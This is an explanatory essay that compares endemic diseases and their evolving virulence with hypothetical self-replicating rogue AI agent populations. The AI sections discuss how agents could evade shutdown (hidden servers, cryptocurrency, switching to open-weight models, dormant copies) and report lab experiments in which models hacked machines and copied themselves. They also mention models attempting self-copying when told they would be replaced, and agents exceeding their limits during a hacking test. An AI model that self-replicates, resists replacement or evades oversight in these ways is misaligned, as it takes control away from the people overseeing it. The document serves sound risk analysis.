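H3N2 has been endemic since 1968, but the viruses that people caught in 1968 are long gone. According to Zinder and colleagues, the H3N2 viruses circulating at any one time mostly descend from a lineage that branched off only two to eight years earlier. The average level of disease can therefore persist for decades while the thing that causes it is replaced many times over. (A rogue AI population might likewise stay the same size while newer models replaced the ones its agents ran on.)

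A defence can then go out of date even when the number of cases has hardly changed. Unlike the measles vaccine, which gives lasting protection, an influenza vaccine has to be updated as the virus changes. Experts review the vaccine's strains every year but do not always change them. For example, the H1N1 strain in the Northern Hemisphere vaccine stayed the same from 2023–24 to 2025–26, while the H3N2 strain changed.

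Vaccination reduces severe illness and death from influenza, but only modestly. CDC estimates that it prevented 180,000 hospital admissions and 12,000 deaths in the United States in 2024–25. By that estimate, it cut deaths by roughly a fifth, from about 57,000 to 45,000. CDC based the calculation on how many people were vaccinated and how well the vaccine protected them, so it leaves out any protection they gave to others. Influenza probably stays within its usual range mostly because people gain immunity by catching it.

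Even that fifth depends on people coming back for another dose. About 58 million American adults had an influenza vaccine in 2025–26, down from nearly 75 million in 2019–20, according to IQVIA data reported by The Straits Times. Katie Reinhart of the CDC told the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit that falling vaccination would make sense as one reason for the high number of admissions in 2025–26, but that it was hard to link the two directly.

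## Myxomatosis in rabbits: whether a lasting infection evolves to be mild

Katzourakis rejected the idea that viruses naturally become milder, but biologists once widely believed it. A pathogen that kills its host can no longer spread from that host, so they expected natural selection to favour harmless strains in the long run. According to *Death is overrated*, this was the conventional wisdom until Roy Anderson and Robert May challenged it with mathematical models.

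The best evidence that an endemic disease can become milder comes from myxomatosis, a viral disease of rabbits. Scientists know when and where the virus arrived, and they kept samples of the original strain, so they could compare it directly with its descendants.

### The release in Australia

Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it gives a native rabbit called the tapeti a skin growth that lasts a few weeks and does little harm. In the European rabbit, a different species, the virus spreads through the body and is usually fatal. Mosquitoes and fleas pick up the virus on their mouthparts when they bite through infected skin and carry it to the next rabbit.

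Settlers introduced wild European rabbits from Britain to Australia in 1859, and the rabbits overran much of the country. In 1950 scientists infected rabbits with myxoma virus at five sites in the Murray Valley to test whether it could control them. The virus spread poorly and seemed to have died out by November. It reappeared in December and spread across much of south-eastern Australia in a single summer, because floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that the released strain killed as many as 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Observers drove for days through country that had been full of rabbits and saw only occasional survivors.

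The virologist Frank Fenner then tracked how the virus changed. Deaths among wild rabbits depend on the rabbits as well as the virus, so he tested each field strain on laboratory rabbits, which belong to the same species but had no history of exposure to the disease. His team gave a small dose of each strain to five or six rabbits and recorded how many died and how long they survived. Six rabbits are too few to distinguish a strain that kills 99% from one that kills 96%, but the deadlier strain usually kills sooner, so survival time helped to tell them apart.

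Fenner and Marshall (1957), in *A comparison of the virulence for European rabbits*, sorted strains into five grades, and later researchers split the third:

| Grade | Laboratory rabbits that die | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| I | Over 99% | Up to 13 days |
| II | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| IIIA | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| IIIB | 70–90% | 23–28 days |
| IV | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| V | Under 50% | Not determined |

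The original strain was grade I. By May 1952, only two of the six strains researchers tested from the second season's outbreaks were still grade I. Grade III strains soon became the most common and remained so for about 30 years.

The virus had become less lethal, and a second release suggests that this did not happen by chance. In June 1952 a French landowner infected two rabbits on his estate with a different strain, which spread across western Europe and killed an estimated 99% of Britain's wild rabbits. Britain had a different climate, and fleas were the main carriers there, but by 1962 grade III strains made up 64% of British samples.

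But a grade III strain still kills 70% to 95% of laboratory rabbits, so it is mild only compared with the strain it replaced.

### Why intermediate strains spread best

Mosquitoes transmit myxoma virus well only when a rabbit's skin contains a lot of it. In laboratory tests, grade I strains reached that level quickly but soon killed the rabbit. The rabbit's immune system quickly suppressed the grade V strain, so few mosquitoes passed it on. Grade IV strains kept virus levels in the skin high for a long time and spread best. Fleas picked up the virus most effectively from rabbits that lived with the disease for several weeks and then died, while rabbits that recovered were poor sources.

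Anderson and May used Fenner's data in 1982 to build a general theory. The first section's simple model gave R0 as β/(γ + m), where β is the transmission rate, γ the recovery rate and m the rate of natural death. If the infection also kills hosts at a rate v, then:

R0 = β / (γ + m + v)

The sum in the denominator is the rate at which hosts stop being infectious for any reason. According to the trade-off theory of virulence, a strain that multiplies faster may be both more contagious and more damaging. If v were instead independent of the other rates, a lower v would always mean a higher R0, and harmless strains would spread best, as biologists used to believe.

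In the simple model, if infection with one strain gives immunity to all of them, the strain with the highest R0 eventually displaces the others because it leaves too few susceptible hosts for them to persist.

Suppose that recovery and natural death together remove infected hosts at a rate of 0.04 a day, so a harmless infection lasts 25 days on average. Suppose also that β is the square root of v, which means that transmission doubles whenever the death rate from infection quadruples. Five possible strains then compare as follows:

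| Death rate from infection (v, per day) | Transmission (β, per day) | Average days infectious | Infected hosts killed | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 23.5 | 6% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 5 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 94% | 1.2 |

The strain that kills half its hosts spreads best. It transmits twice as fast as the strain above it in the table, and its hosts stay infectious for more than half as long. The next strain down doubles transmission again, but its hosts are infectious for only 5 days instead of 12.5, so it infects fewer hosts in total.

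This result depends on transmission rising by less and less as the death rate rises, an assumption that *Virulence and Pathogen Multiplication* traces to the original theory. If transmission doubled whenever the death rate doubled, R0 would keep rising with v and the deadliest strain would spread best.

An intermediate optimum can also be very harmful, as in this example. Evolution would make the deadliest strains in the table less lethal and the mildest ones more lethal. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* makes the same point and describes the evidence for the trade-off across pathogens as ambiguous.

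Even for myxomatosis, Anderson and May lacked evidence for part of the formula. According to *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination*, they assumed that all strains transmitted equally well. The trade-off in their model came from the recovery rate, because rabbits that survived the more lethal strains took longer to recover. Massad later used the flea experiments, in which transmission rose with virulence except at very high levels, and also found that intermediate virulence was best for the virus.

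### Resistant rabbits and deadlier strains

The rabbits also evolved resistance. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught previously uninfected rabbits from successive generations and infected them with the same grade III strain. The share that died fell from 90% to 26% over seven yearly outbreaks. Resistant rabbits still caught the virus, but their immune systems controlled it better.

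Grade III strains were the most common in the wild, although grade IV strains had spread best from laboratory rabbits. Resistance among wild rabbits probably explains the difference, because a resistant rabbit with a grade III strain has a milder illness, more like the one a grade IV strain causes in a laboratory rabbit.

Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, combined results from Australian tests up to 1995. The rabbits' resistance rose quickly for about 10 years, levelled off for another 10 to 15, then rose quickly again. By the 1990s, most wild rabbits recovered easily from the strain that had killed nearly all their ancestors.

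If the virus had stayed the same, myxomatosis would have become a fairly minor disease. But *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2017) found that most of the 1990s strains tested were highly lethal to laboratory rabbits, and some killed faster than the original strain. Penn State's *Viruses up their game in arms race with immune system* describes the laboratory rabbits as a "common garden", because their lack of resistance lets researchers compare viruses from different decades fairly. Many of these rabbits' immune systems collapsed in a way similar to septic shock, instead of the rabbits developing the usual skin growths.

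Strains of this kind killed at most about half of the wild rabbits they infected in the same period. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues conclude in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (2022) that these strains behaved in the wild like grade IV or V strains.

The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose the hosts evolve resistance that cuts the death rate from every strain to a quarter but leaves transmission and recovery unchanged. The old strain, with v = 0.04, now kills only 20% of the hosts it infects, and its R0 rises to 4. But the strain with v = 0.16 now has an R0 of 5, so it takes over. It kills 50% of the resistant hosts it infects, the same share the old strain killed before resistance evolved. If resistance cuts the death rate to a quarter again, the strain with v = 0.64 takes over and also kills half of the hosts it infects.

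Over these stages, the hosts would become 16 times better at surviving infection, as measured by the daily death rate, and the virus would come to kill 94% of hosts without that resistance. Someone who counted only deaths in the wild could miss both changes, because the fatality rate would be 50% at the end of each stage.

There is no continuous record of deaths among wild rabbits to compare with this. Field estimates from Lake Urana between 1968 and 1971 suggest that no more than about 40% of infected young rabbits died, fairly close to the result for wild rabbits in the 1990s. The two figures come from different places and methods, so their similarity is only a rough sign of stability. They also show how much harm a disease can still do after decades of evolution. In the early 1990s, Australia's rabbit population was perhaps 5% of its earlier size in farming areas and 25% in the drier rangelands.

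British strains seem to have followed a similar course. In 1976 nearly 80% of rabbits from one site survived a grade III strain, and by 1981 the deadlier grade II strains made up 36% of British samples. Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues found in *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* (2017) that recent British strains could cause the same kind of collapse in laboratory rabbits. These strains share almost no mutations with the Australian ones, so resistance in the rabbits probably drove the change in both countries.

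This may not be a simple return to the virulence of 1950. In laboratory rabbits, the modern strains kill partly by letting bacteria invade the body. Antibacterial drugs lengthened the average survival of rabbits infected with one modern strain from 11.7 to 16.1 days, but made no difference with the original strain. Kerr and colleagues therefore doubt that the old and new virulence grades are directly comparable.

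The modern strains also vary widely. Among those from 2012 to 2015, one killed all six ordinary laboratory rabbits in about nine days on average. Another killed five of six ordinary rabbits, but none of six from a breeding line that turned out to have some resistance. (The researchers ended that trial after 23 days.)

Cooke and colleagues also dispute that the rabbits and the virus simply drove each other's evolution. They link the second rise in resistance to European rabbit fleas, which were released in Australia from 1968 and spread the disease among young rabbits in winter. Food shortages may explain the earlier plateau, because many rabbits that survived myxomatosis then starved before they could breed. Cooke (2024), in *Problems with Fenner and Marshall's method of estimating myxoma virus virulence*, still concludes that the virus kept pace with the rabbits partly by becoming more virulent.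 The disagreement is mostly about what caused the escalation and how steady it was.

### When killing the host costs the pathogen little

The trade-off theory predicts that a pathogen will become milder when it kills so quickly that it loses more transmission than it gains. The original myxoma strain fits, since it killed rabbits in 10 to 12 days. When scientists experimentally released another highly lethal strain, field strains also displaced it.

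The prediction fails if hosts pass on the infection before they become seriously ill, because v then has little effect on R0. Markov and colleagues made this argument about COVID-19.

Insects can also help a pathogen spread from a severely ill host. A bedridden person meets few other people, but mosquitoes can still bite that person and carry malaria to someone else. According to *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, Paul Ewald used a trade-off argument to explain why diseases that insects carry can be so severe. But even with insects, the host's death still limits spread. Myxoma virus depends heavily on them and still became less lethal at first, because it spread best from rabbits that stayed alive for several weeks.

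A pathogen can also lose transmission without killing anyone. *Death is overrated* suggests that detection may limit virulence, as when a farmer notices a sick animal and removes it from the herd. (It is less clear whether causing harm would cost a rogue AI population anything.)

### Marek's disease and leaky vaccines

Some vaccines, which biologists call leaky, keep a host alive without stopping it from spreading the infection. In the formula, a leaky vaccine works much like the rabbits' resistance. It lowers the death rate from infection, so strains that would otherwise kill their hosts too quickly can spread. A vaccine that blocks transmission completely does not have this effect because, as *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains, vaccinated hosts then cannot pass on any strain.

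Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, is the best-studied example. Infected birds shed the virus from their feather follicles, and other birds inhale it in dust. Until the 1950s the disease mostly caused a mild paralysis and few birds died, but some of today's strains can kill every unvaccinated bird in a flock. Farmers have used leaky vaccines against Marek's disease since 1970.

In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (2015), Read, Baigent and colleagues infected groups of 20 vaccinated or unvaccinated chicks with one of five strains. The mildest strain killed 60% of the unvaccinated birds over two months, and the two deadliest killed all of them within ten days. Nearly all the vaccinated birds survived for most of the experiment.

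Dust from the cages showed how much virus the birds had shed. Unvaccinated birds with the deadliest strains died before they could shed much. Vaccination reduced the amount of virus in the dust at any one time, but vaccinated birds lived so much longer that they shed far more of the deadliest strains in total.

In a second experiment, Read and colleagues housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. When the infected birds were also unvaccinated, neither of the two deadliest strains spread to any healthy bird. When the infected birds had been vaccinated, every healthy bird caught the virus and died.

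A third strain was only slightly less lethal than those two and took six days longer to kill all the unvaccinated birds. The extra time was enough for it to infect all their healthy companions. A small difference in how quickly a strain kills can therefore determine whether it spreads at all.

Read and colleagues also tested the deadliest strain in modern commercial chickens whose mothers had been vaccinated. Vaccinated birds infected all their companions, including the vaccinated ones. Vaccination kept companions from dying but made them infectious for about two weeks longer, so the strain could persist in a fully vaccinated flock.

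The experiments show that vaccination can keep very lethal strains in circulation, but not that it produced them. Marek's disease was already becoming more severe in the 1950s, before the first vaccine. Other changes in poultry farming could also favour virulence. For example, farmers now slaughter meat chickens at about half the age they once did, so a strain loses less by killing its host early. *Livestock disease resilience* reports that virulence repeatedly jumped soon after new vaccines came into use, but that direct evidence of a causal link is still lacking.

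Leaky vaccines can also protect unvaccinated birds. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* argues that vaccinated birds often carry less virus and so expose others to a smaller dose. *Livestock disease resilience* describes experiments in which unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill when they caught the virus from vaccinated companions than from unvaccinated ones. This is compatible with Read and colleagues' results, because the harm they found came from strains that could hardly spread without vaccination.

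A leaky vaccine does not necessarily make a pathogen more dangerous. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, point out that the theory relied heavily on one form of the trade-off and ignored other ways a pathogen might evolve. Human vaccines have apparently not made the diseases they target more virulent, although Read and colleagues note that most either block transmission, are not widely used or are fairly new.

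Vaccination has greatly reduced the poultry industry's losses from Marek's disease, but the virus is now much deadlier to unvaccinated chickens than it was in 1950. As with the rabbits, deaths among protected birds are a poor guide to how dangerous the virus has become.

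## Rogue AI: the claim that a tolerated population would level off

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, predicted that AI agents able to copy themselves could become like "an endemic virus that is hard to shut down". He thought their number would probably level off, but he did not expect the result to be mild.

An AI agent combines a model with software that lets it act, for example by browsing the web, running programs or sending payments. To keep running and start more agents, a rogue population mainly needs computing power and the money to rent it.

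An agent can count as rogue without rebelling against its owner. Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, imagines a world in which 70% of rogue agents try to earn money, and most of those send some of it to the people who launched them. He still calls them rogue because they operate beyond anyone's control.

### Two kinds of replicator

Some agents would copy their own model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. These files are large. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested one open-weight model whose weights take up about 119 GB. A copy also needs powerful hardware, but once running it no longer depends on anyone else's model, so defenders would have to disable every copy separately.

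Other agents would copy only small text files and call a model that someone else runs. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from March 2026, gives the example of OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. Everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another, such as its personality and instructions, fits in about 50 KB of text. The rest of the software is free to download, so the agent has to move less than a millionth as much data as one that copies its weights.

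Suppose an owner asks such an agent to set up a copy of itself on a rented server, then forgets about it. If the copy can pay its own bills and make more copies, a rogue population has begun without anyone stealing a model.

These agents are vulnerable because the company running the model can refuse their requests. In March 2026 the essayist thought only the most advanced models could keep an agent going for long, which gave a few companies a lot of power to stop the first wave. That power will shrink as open-weight models improve, because a blocked agent can switch to a model that no company controls. The essayist therefore expects the two kinds of replicator to merge eventually.

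### Why defenders might tolerate a population

According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, hosting companies can close rogue agents' servers, model providers can block their requests, payment companies can cut off their money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in their software. Each measure would stop some agents, but an agent that hides its server, pays in cryptocurrency and uses an open-weight model could escape most of them. Segerie points out that the population needs to survive in only one place to spread again.

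Ordinary malware already recovers in this way. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in a joint operation against Emotet, a widespread malware network. It was spreading again within a year. (People presumably rebuilt it, so the case shows how hard such networks are to remove, but not that software can recover by itself.)

More thorough measures would do enormous damage. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND Corporation study, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways to stop a rogue AI that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat: disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue AI. Vox wrote that killing a rogue AI might require "killing the internet, or large parts of it".

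No government would shut down the internet to get rid of a small population of online scammers, and Vermeer was not writing about such a population. Toleration becomes an option because the measures that might remove every agent make sense only against a much worse threat than a small population seems to pose. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments could eliminate the rogue agents only by shutting down most data centres, which would do too much damage. They go after the most harmful agents first, and the total number of agents keeps growing.

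The AI tools may not offer an easier solution. Vermeer discussed a program that would hunt rogue agents and another, "digital vermin", that would compete with them for computing resources. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, similarly suggests that people may need to release agents that act as "white blood cells". But Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, thinks a hunter would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, and notes that Vermeer himself was unsure whether digital vermin could compete. *Personality Self-Replicators* adds, in a reply to a reader, that defensive agents that spread by themselves would have to spend resources on defence, while their rivals could spend everything on survival and copying.

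### Would the numbers level off?

Segerie argues that if an agent pays $1 an hour for computing power and can reliably earn more than that, it can spend the surplus on copies, which can do the same. The population then grows exponentially. He expects growth to stop at some point but does not say at what level, and his argument does not depend on the level.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 essay, imagines open-source agents that can cover their own computing costs. In the discussion below it, one reader expects growth to end in "some kind of equilibrium" because too many agents would deprive each other of resources. This resembles the way an epidemic slows as it runs out of susceptible people. Another participant says there is no equilibrium, because attackers and defenders keep getting smarter and building new infrastructure.

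Both could be right. Competition may limit how many agents can survive at any moment, while better models and defences keep changing that limit.

In Ånestrand's scenario, the limit on the rogue AI population changes over time. The population grows to about 100,000 in November 2026 without reaching what he calls "saturation", the point at which various bottlenecks make further growth difficult. In early 2027 a stronger model leaks and replaces most of the existing agents, and the population grows to about a million, then to 1.7 million by the middle of the year. Someone who saw growth slow before the leak might have thought the population was leveling off, but the new model would have changed what the population could do and how many agents could survive.

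Detection could also limit the numbers. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in a 2024 reply to Segerie that rogue agents become easier to find and shut down as they do more work and spend more money. In the same discussion, Hjalmar Wijk thought that shutting down every rogue operation might be quite tough but that limiting their scale was certainly possible.

Wijk comes close to describing a tolerated population, but police and computing companies would have to keep looking for large operations to keep it small. In Dowdle's terms this is control, and the population's size would depend on how much effort they continued to make.

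### Would the agents stay mild?

Segerie worries most about what happens after the population stops growing. The surviving agents will tend to be those best at avoiding shutdown and obtaining resources, so he expects selection to push the population towards eventually taking over. He puts a 60% probability on a gradual and irreversible loss of control if agents can fully adapt, which includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown.

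He expects AI to do a lot of good before agents can adapt fully, and thinks this will encourage people to keep developing it. He clarified in the discussion that agents would adapt mainly through human effort rather than blind selection. He expects people in the open-source community to make models cheaper and easier to run for their own reasons, and rogue agents to benefit from those improvements.

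*Personality Self-Replicators* is more reassuring about the early stages. It predicts that text-file replicators will run scams, send spam and use up computing power, much as human criminals already do, but on a larger scale and at lower cost. The closest comparison is computer viruses, which waste people's time and money and damage trust but do not threaten civilisation.

But the essayist does not expect that comparison to hold indefinitely. An agent can change its own text files, and any change that helps it spread will become more common in later copies. Once this process is well under way, the population may become much harder or even impossible to stop. The essayist also expects the harm to vary greatly as agents and defences improve.

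A reader of the same essay gives the best argument that the threat would stay mild. Fraud, blackmail and theft make up a small part of the economy compared with trade that benefits both sides. If that remains true, most self-replicating agents may make their money honestly, and people may welcome them as trading partners. The reader also expects agents to multiply quickly until they reach the "carrying capacity" of their environment, the number it can support.

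This argument is about what most agents do, so it doesn't show that the total harm would be small. Only 3% of the rogue agents in Ånestrand's scenario have destructive goals, but in a population of 100,000, that would be 3,000 agents. Similarly, malaria kills many people even though few cases are fatal.

Honest work may also be hard for rogue agents to find. One participant in the discussion of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that AI companies can run the same kind of agent more cheaply, because they buy computing power in bulk and already have customers. Another points out that legitimate businesses will not use up the opportunities for scams and ransomware. If both are right, competition would push independent agents towards crime. Harmful agents would also have a reason to look harmless, as another reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* observes, so people could not easily tell which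 ones to tolerate.

Ngo is less worried for a different reason. He expects rogue agents to fall behind the leading AI laboratories, because the agents would have far less computing power and would constantly have to avoid attempts to shut them down. He compares worrying about them to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive.

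Ngo limits this argument to models of roughly human ability or slightly above, and agrees that superintelligent replicators would be terrible. His argument is also about relative importance, so a population could fall further behind the laboratories every year and still defraud more people than the year before.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher in that discussion, thought there was about a 60% chance that Ngo was right. He did not find this reassuring enough, because rogue agents might have time to catch up if the laboratories slowed down for safety reasons.

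### Containment without removal

Gruetzemacher comes closest to setting conditions for tolerating a rogue AI, although he is concerned with catastrophic incidents rather than everyday nuisances. His framework includes an "ARA swarm" (ARA stands for autonomous replication and adaptation), which consists of many fairly simple agents spread across cloud servers and consumer devices. The swarm is hard to eradicate because the agents are so widespread and keep copying themselves.

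Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps. Containment means cutting the AI off from the infrastructure it needs, such as data centres, networks or power, until it can no longer operate freely. He explicitly accepts that copies of the AI may survive in a contained state. Neutralisation then removes the threat itself.

Defenders must not relax containment before neutralising the threat, because doing so "essentially resets the clock" to the conditions before containment. A contained AI may have hidden dormant copies that reactivate when networks reopen. Even without such a plan, copies may restart once they regain access to computers. Malaria similarly returned in Sri Lanka after the country stopped spraying while transmission was still possible.

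Gruetzemacher notes that defenders could instead leave some containment measures in place indefinitely. He doubts they would, because keeping networks disconnected would be extremely costly and defenders would be tempted to reconnect them if the rogue AI stayed quiet. So he accepts that a rogue AI may survive for a time, but he doesn't predict that a surviving population would remain steady or do little harm.

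The positions compare as follows:

| Position | Would the number stay steady? | Would the agents stay mild? |
|---|---|---|
| Segerie | Probably plateaus, at no stated level | No, selection makes them more dangerous |
| *Personality Self-Replicators* | No such claim | At first, but probably not once they evolve |
| Reader who expects trading partners | Rises to what the environment can support | Yes, for most agents |
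| Ngo | No such claim, though large groups attract attention | A minor threat compared with other AI risks |
| Ånestrand | Continues to grow | No, some cause serious damage |
| Reader who expects an equilibrium | Yes, in some form | No such claim |
| Gruetzemacher | No such claim | Only while containment lasts |

Nobody in the table claims that a tolerated population would settle at one level and stay there permanently. Anyone arguing that it would stay both small and harmless would have to combine Segerie's claim of a plateau with the claim of mildness made by people who reject his view of the danger. The reader who expects trading partners comes closest to claiming both, but also expects the environment to fill up with agents, so the population might not be small.

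Several of these positions come from short comments on internet forums, and none of the people who took these positions had a real population to observe. The next section covers two attempts to model one.

### What replication tests have found

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of tests covering the separate skills a replicating agent would need: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running. It also covers agents that depend on someone else's model.

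Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The tests measured each skill separately, so a high score did not show that the model could complete the whole process.

Air and colleagues report that in AISI's later figures, measured replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously during its evaluations.

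In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that AI agents had completed the whole process in a controlled experiment. The agents broke into a test machine and set up a working copy of an open-weight model on it without human help. The results below leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Released | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
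| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Best open-weight model tested | Not given | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead of copying themselves. The open-weight models copied themselves, and some of the copies made further copies. In one run, a model given a single instruction spread through a chain of machines on three continents, and the researchers stopped it after three copies.

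These results weaken one of the essayist's reassurances. *Personality Self-Replicators* assumed that only models advanced enough to pose a real risk of takeover could copy their own weights, but two months later, fairly small open-weight models did so in a laboratory. Stealing the weights of a leading company's model is still much harder, but a rogue population doesn't need the best model available to exist.

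Air and colleagues acknowledge that they made the test machines easy targets, left out the defences that real organisations use, and told the agents which machine to attack. A copy also needs a machine with suitable graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is likely to be finding such machines that are also reachable and poorly protected. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) showed that AI agents could spread across a test network.

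The agents in the May experiment were also following instructions. In other experiments, some models have tried to copy themselves in particular situations, such as after being told that a newer model would replace them. But the evidence so far gives more reason to expect a person to start the first rogue population than a model to start one spontaneously. *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a technology entrepreneur who openly wants to release self-replicating agents.

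### The scenario for November 2026

No self-sustaining population of rogue AI agents is publicly known as of autumn 2026. Ånestrand's scenario has about 100,000 by November.

He published his timeline in May 2025 and was roughly right about what AI systems would be able to do. In it, the first model able to replicate without human control appears in early 2026, and the first wave of rogue agents follows in mid-2026, after someone releases a capable open-weight model. The experiment by Air and colleagues fits that schedule fairly well, at least under laboratory conditions, but no rogue population was reported afterward.

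Missing a date by a few months does not show that Ånestrand was wrong about the direction, because a scenario is only one possible future. But it does show that a laboratory demonstration is not enough to predict a population. Outside the laboratory, an agent has to find computers it can use, keep access to them by paying or by other means, and make new copies faster than old ones fail. *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that many experiments with self-funding agents fail, and that the successes are hard to verify because of people selling advice on how to make money with such agents.

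The nearest real event was the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. About 700 OpenAI agents took part during a test of their hacking ability. According to *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, an essay written after the attack, the agents had fixed computing budgets and stopped when these ran out. They acted outside their intended limits but could not keep themselves going.

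People who follow the subject disagree about when a real population will appear. One participant in the discussion of that essay gives a 20% chance that self-spreading AI agents will be loose on the internet by the end of 2026, and 80% by the end of 2027. In the discussion of *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a reader predicts the first case by July 2027. These are individual guesses, and the participant who gave the percentages later admitted to remembering the experiment by Guan and colleagues as less advanced than it was.

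That participant also expects the first case to be "mostly a curiosity". It would hit badly protected computers and cause some financial losses, perhaps no worse than those from existing malware, and most people would move on. This forecast is plausible for the first population, but it doesn't address what its successors would do.

A small population could also already exist unnoticed, because an agent that causes no obvious harm looks much like any other online service that sends requests to an AI model. 100,000 agents of the kind Ånestrand describes would be much harder to miss, since about 20,000 of them would be engaged in cyberwarfare. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against a population of that size, but weak evidence against a few dozen quiet agents.

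## What two models of AI agent populations say about a fixed level

Two papers from 2026 model the size of a population of harmful AI agents. One predicts a stable level, while the other, in its basic form, predicts that no level is stable. There was no real rogue population to observe, so the models mainly show which assumptions would make a population level off.

### A stable level that moves

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of malicious instructions from one AI agent to another. Defenders can clean an infected agent, but it gains no immunity and can be reinfected immediately. Epidemiologists call this an SIS model, because individuals go from susceptible to infectious and back to susceptible. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) notes that this kind of model suits computer viruses as well as diseases that leave no lasting immunity.

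The total number of agents, N, stays at 40,000, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. These are agents that people already run, so the model does not cover rogue agents that rent computers and start copies of themselves. It can represent such a population only if N is instead taken to be the number of places where a rogue agent could run.

The model counts time in cycles. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts a few others and infects some of them, and defenders clean a share of all infected agents. Zhang and colleagues turn these into two continuous rates, b for spread and c for cleaning:

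b = ln(1 + contacts × success rate)

c = −ln(1 − share cleaned per cycle)

The logarithms only convert the units. If an infected agent infects two others in a cycle, one infected agent has become three, and continuous growth at a rate of ln 3 also triples a number in one cycle. The number of infected agents, I, then changes as follows:

change in I = bI(1 − I/N) − cI

The bracket is the share of agents that are still susceptible. At equilibrium the two terms are equal, which gives:

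I* = N(1 − c/b)

As in the disease models, this equilibrium is stable whenever b is larger than c, so infections return to their equilibrium level after a small disturbance. R0 here is b/c, and the susceptible share at equilibrium is again 1/R0.

Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per cycle and tested five language models, whose success rates ranged from 40% to 84%. Contacts multiplied by success rate therefore ranged from 2.0 to 4.2. If defenders clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, 95–97% of all agents end up infected. If they clean half, 37–58% end up infected, depending on the model.

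Now suppose that defenders decide to tolerate 2,000 infected agents, or 5% of the total. Zhang and colleagues did not examine this case, but their equation shows what it would take:

| Contacts × success rate | Share cleaned per cycle | Stable level | Infected agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 65% | 5% | 2,000 |
| 2.0 | 60% | 17% | 6,600 |
| 4.2 | 65% | 37% | 14,700 |
| 4.2 | 79% | 5% | 2,000 |

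With a product of 2.0, b is ln 3, or about 1.10. To hold the level at 5%, c must be 95% of b, or about 1.04, so defenders must clean about 65% of infected agents every cycle. If the product then rises to 4.2 and defenders keep cleaning at the same rate, b rises to about 1.65 and the equilibrium to 37%. The infection level gets most of the way there in about seven cycles.

The new equilibrium is seven times as high as the old one. It is also even more stable, because infections return to it about ten times faster after a small disturbance.

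The low level is also sensitive to small lapses in defence. If defenders clean 60% instead of 65%, infections more than triple. A low equilibrium requires b and c to be nearly equal, so a small change in either is large relative to the gap between them.

For the same reason, tolerating a few infected agents takes nearly as much cleaning as removing them all. With a product of 2.0, defenders must clean 65% of infected agents per cycle to hold the infection at 5%, and more than two thirds to eliminate it. However, the last few infected agents may be much harder to find than the rest, which the model does not account for.

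Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning alone cannot prevent widespread infection, but their equation does not quite support this. It implies that cleaning more than 81% of infected agents per cycle would end the infection even with the least resistant model they tested. They tried cleaning rates of only 5% and 50%. They may still be right in practice, since few defenders could find four fifths of infected agents in every cycle.

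They also expect real infections to spread more slowly than they projected. Messages from people and other agents would distract an agent from the malicious instructions, someone might notice and intervene, and some owners may have restricted what their agents can do. These factors would lower b and therefore the equilibrium.

The model also treats all agents as alike. According to *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026), differences between individuals help an infection take hold in an SIS model but lower its final level when transmission is high. A varied population of agents might therefore be harder to clear completely but have fewer infected agents than the equation predicts.

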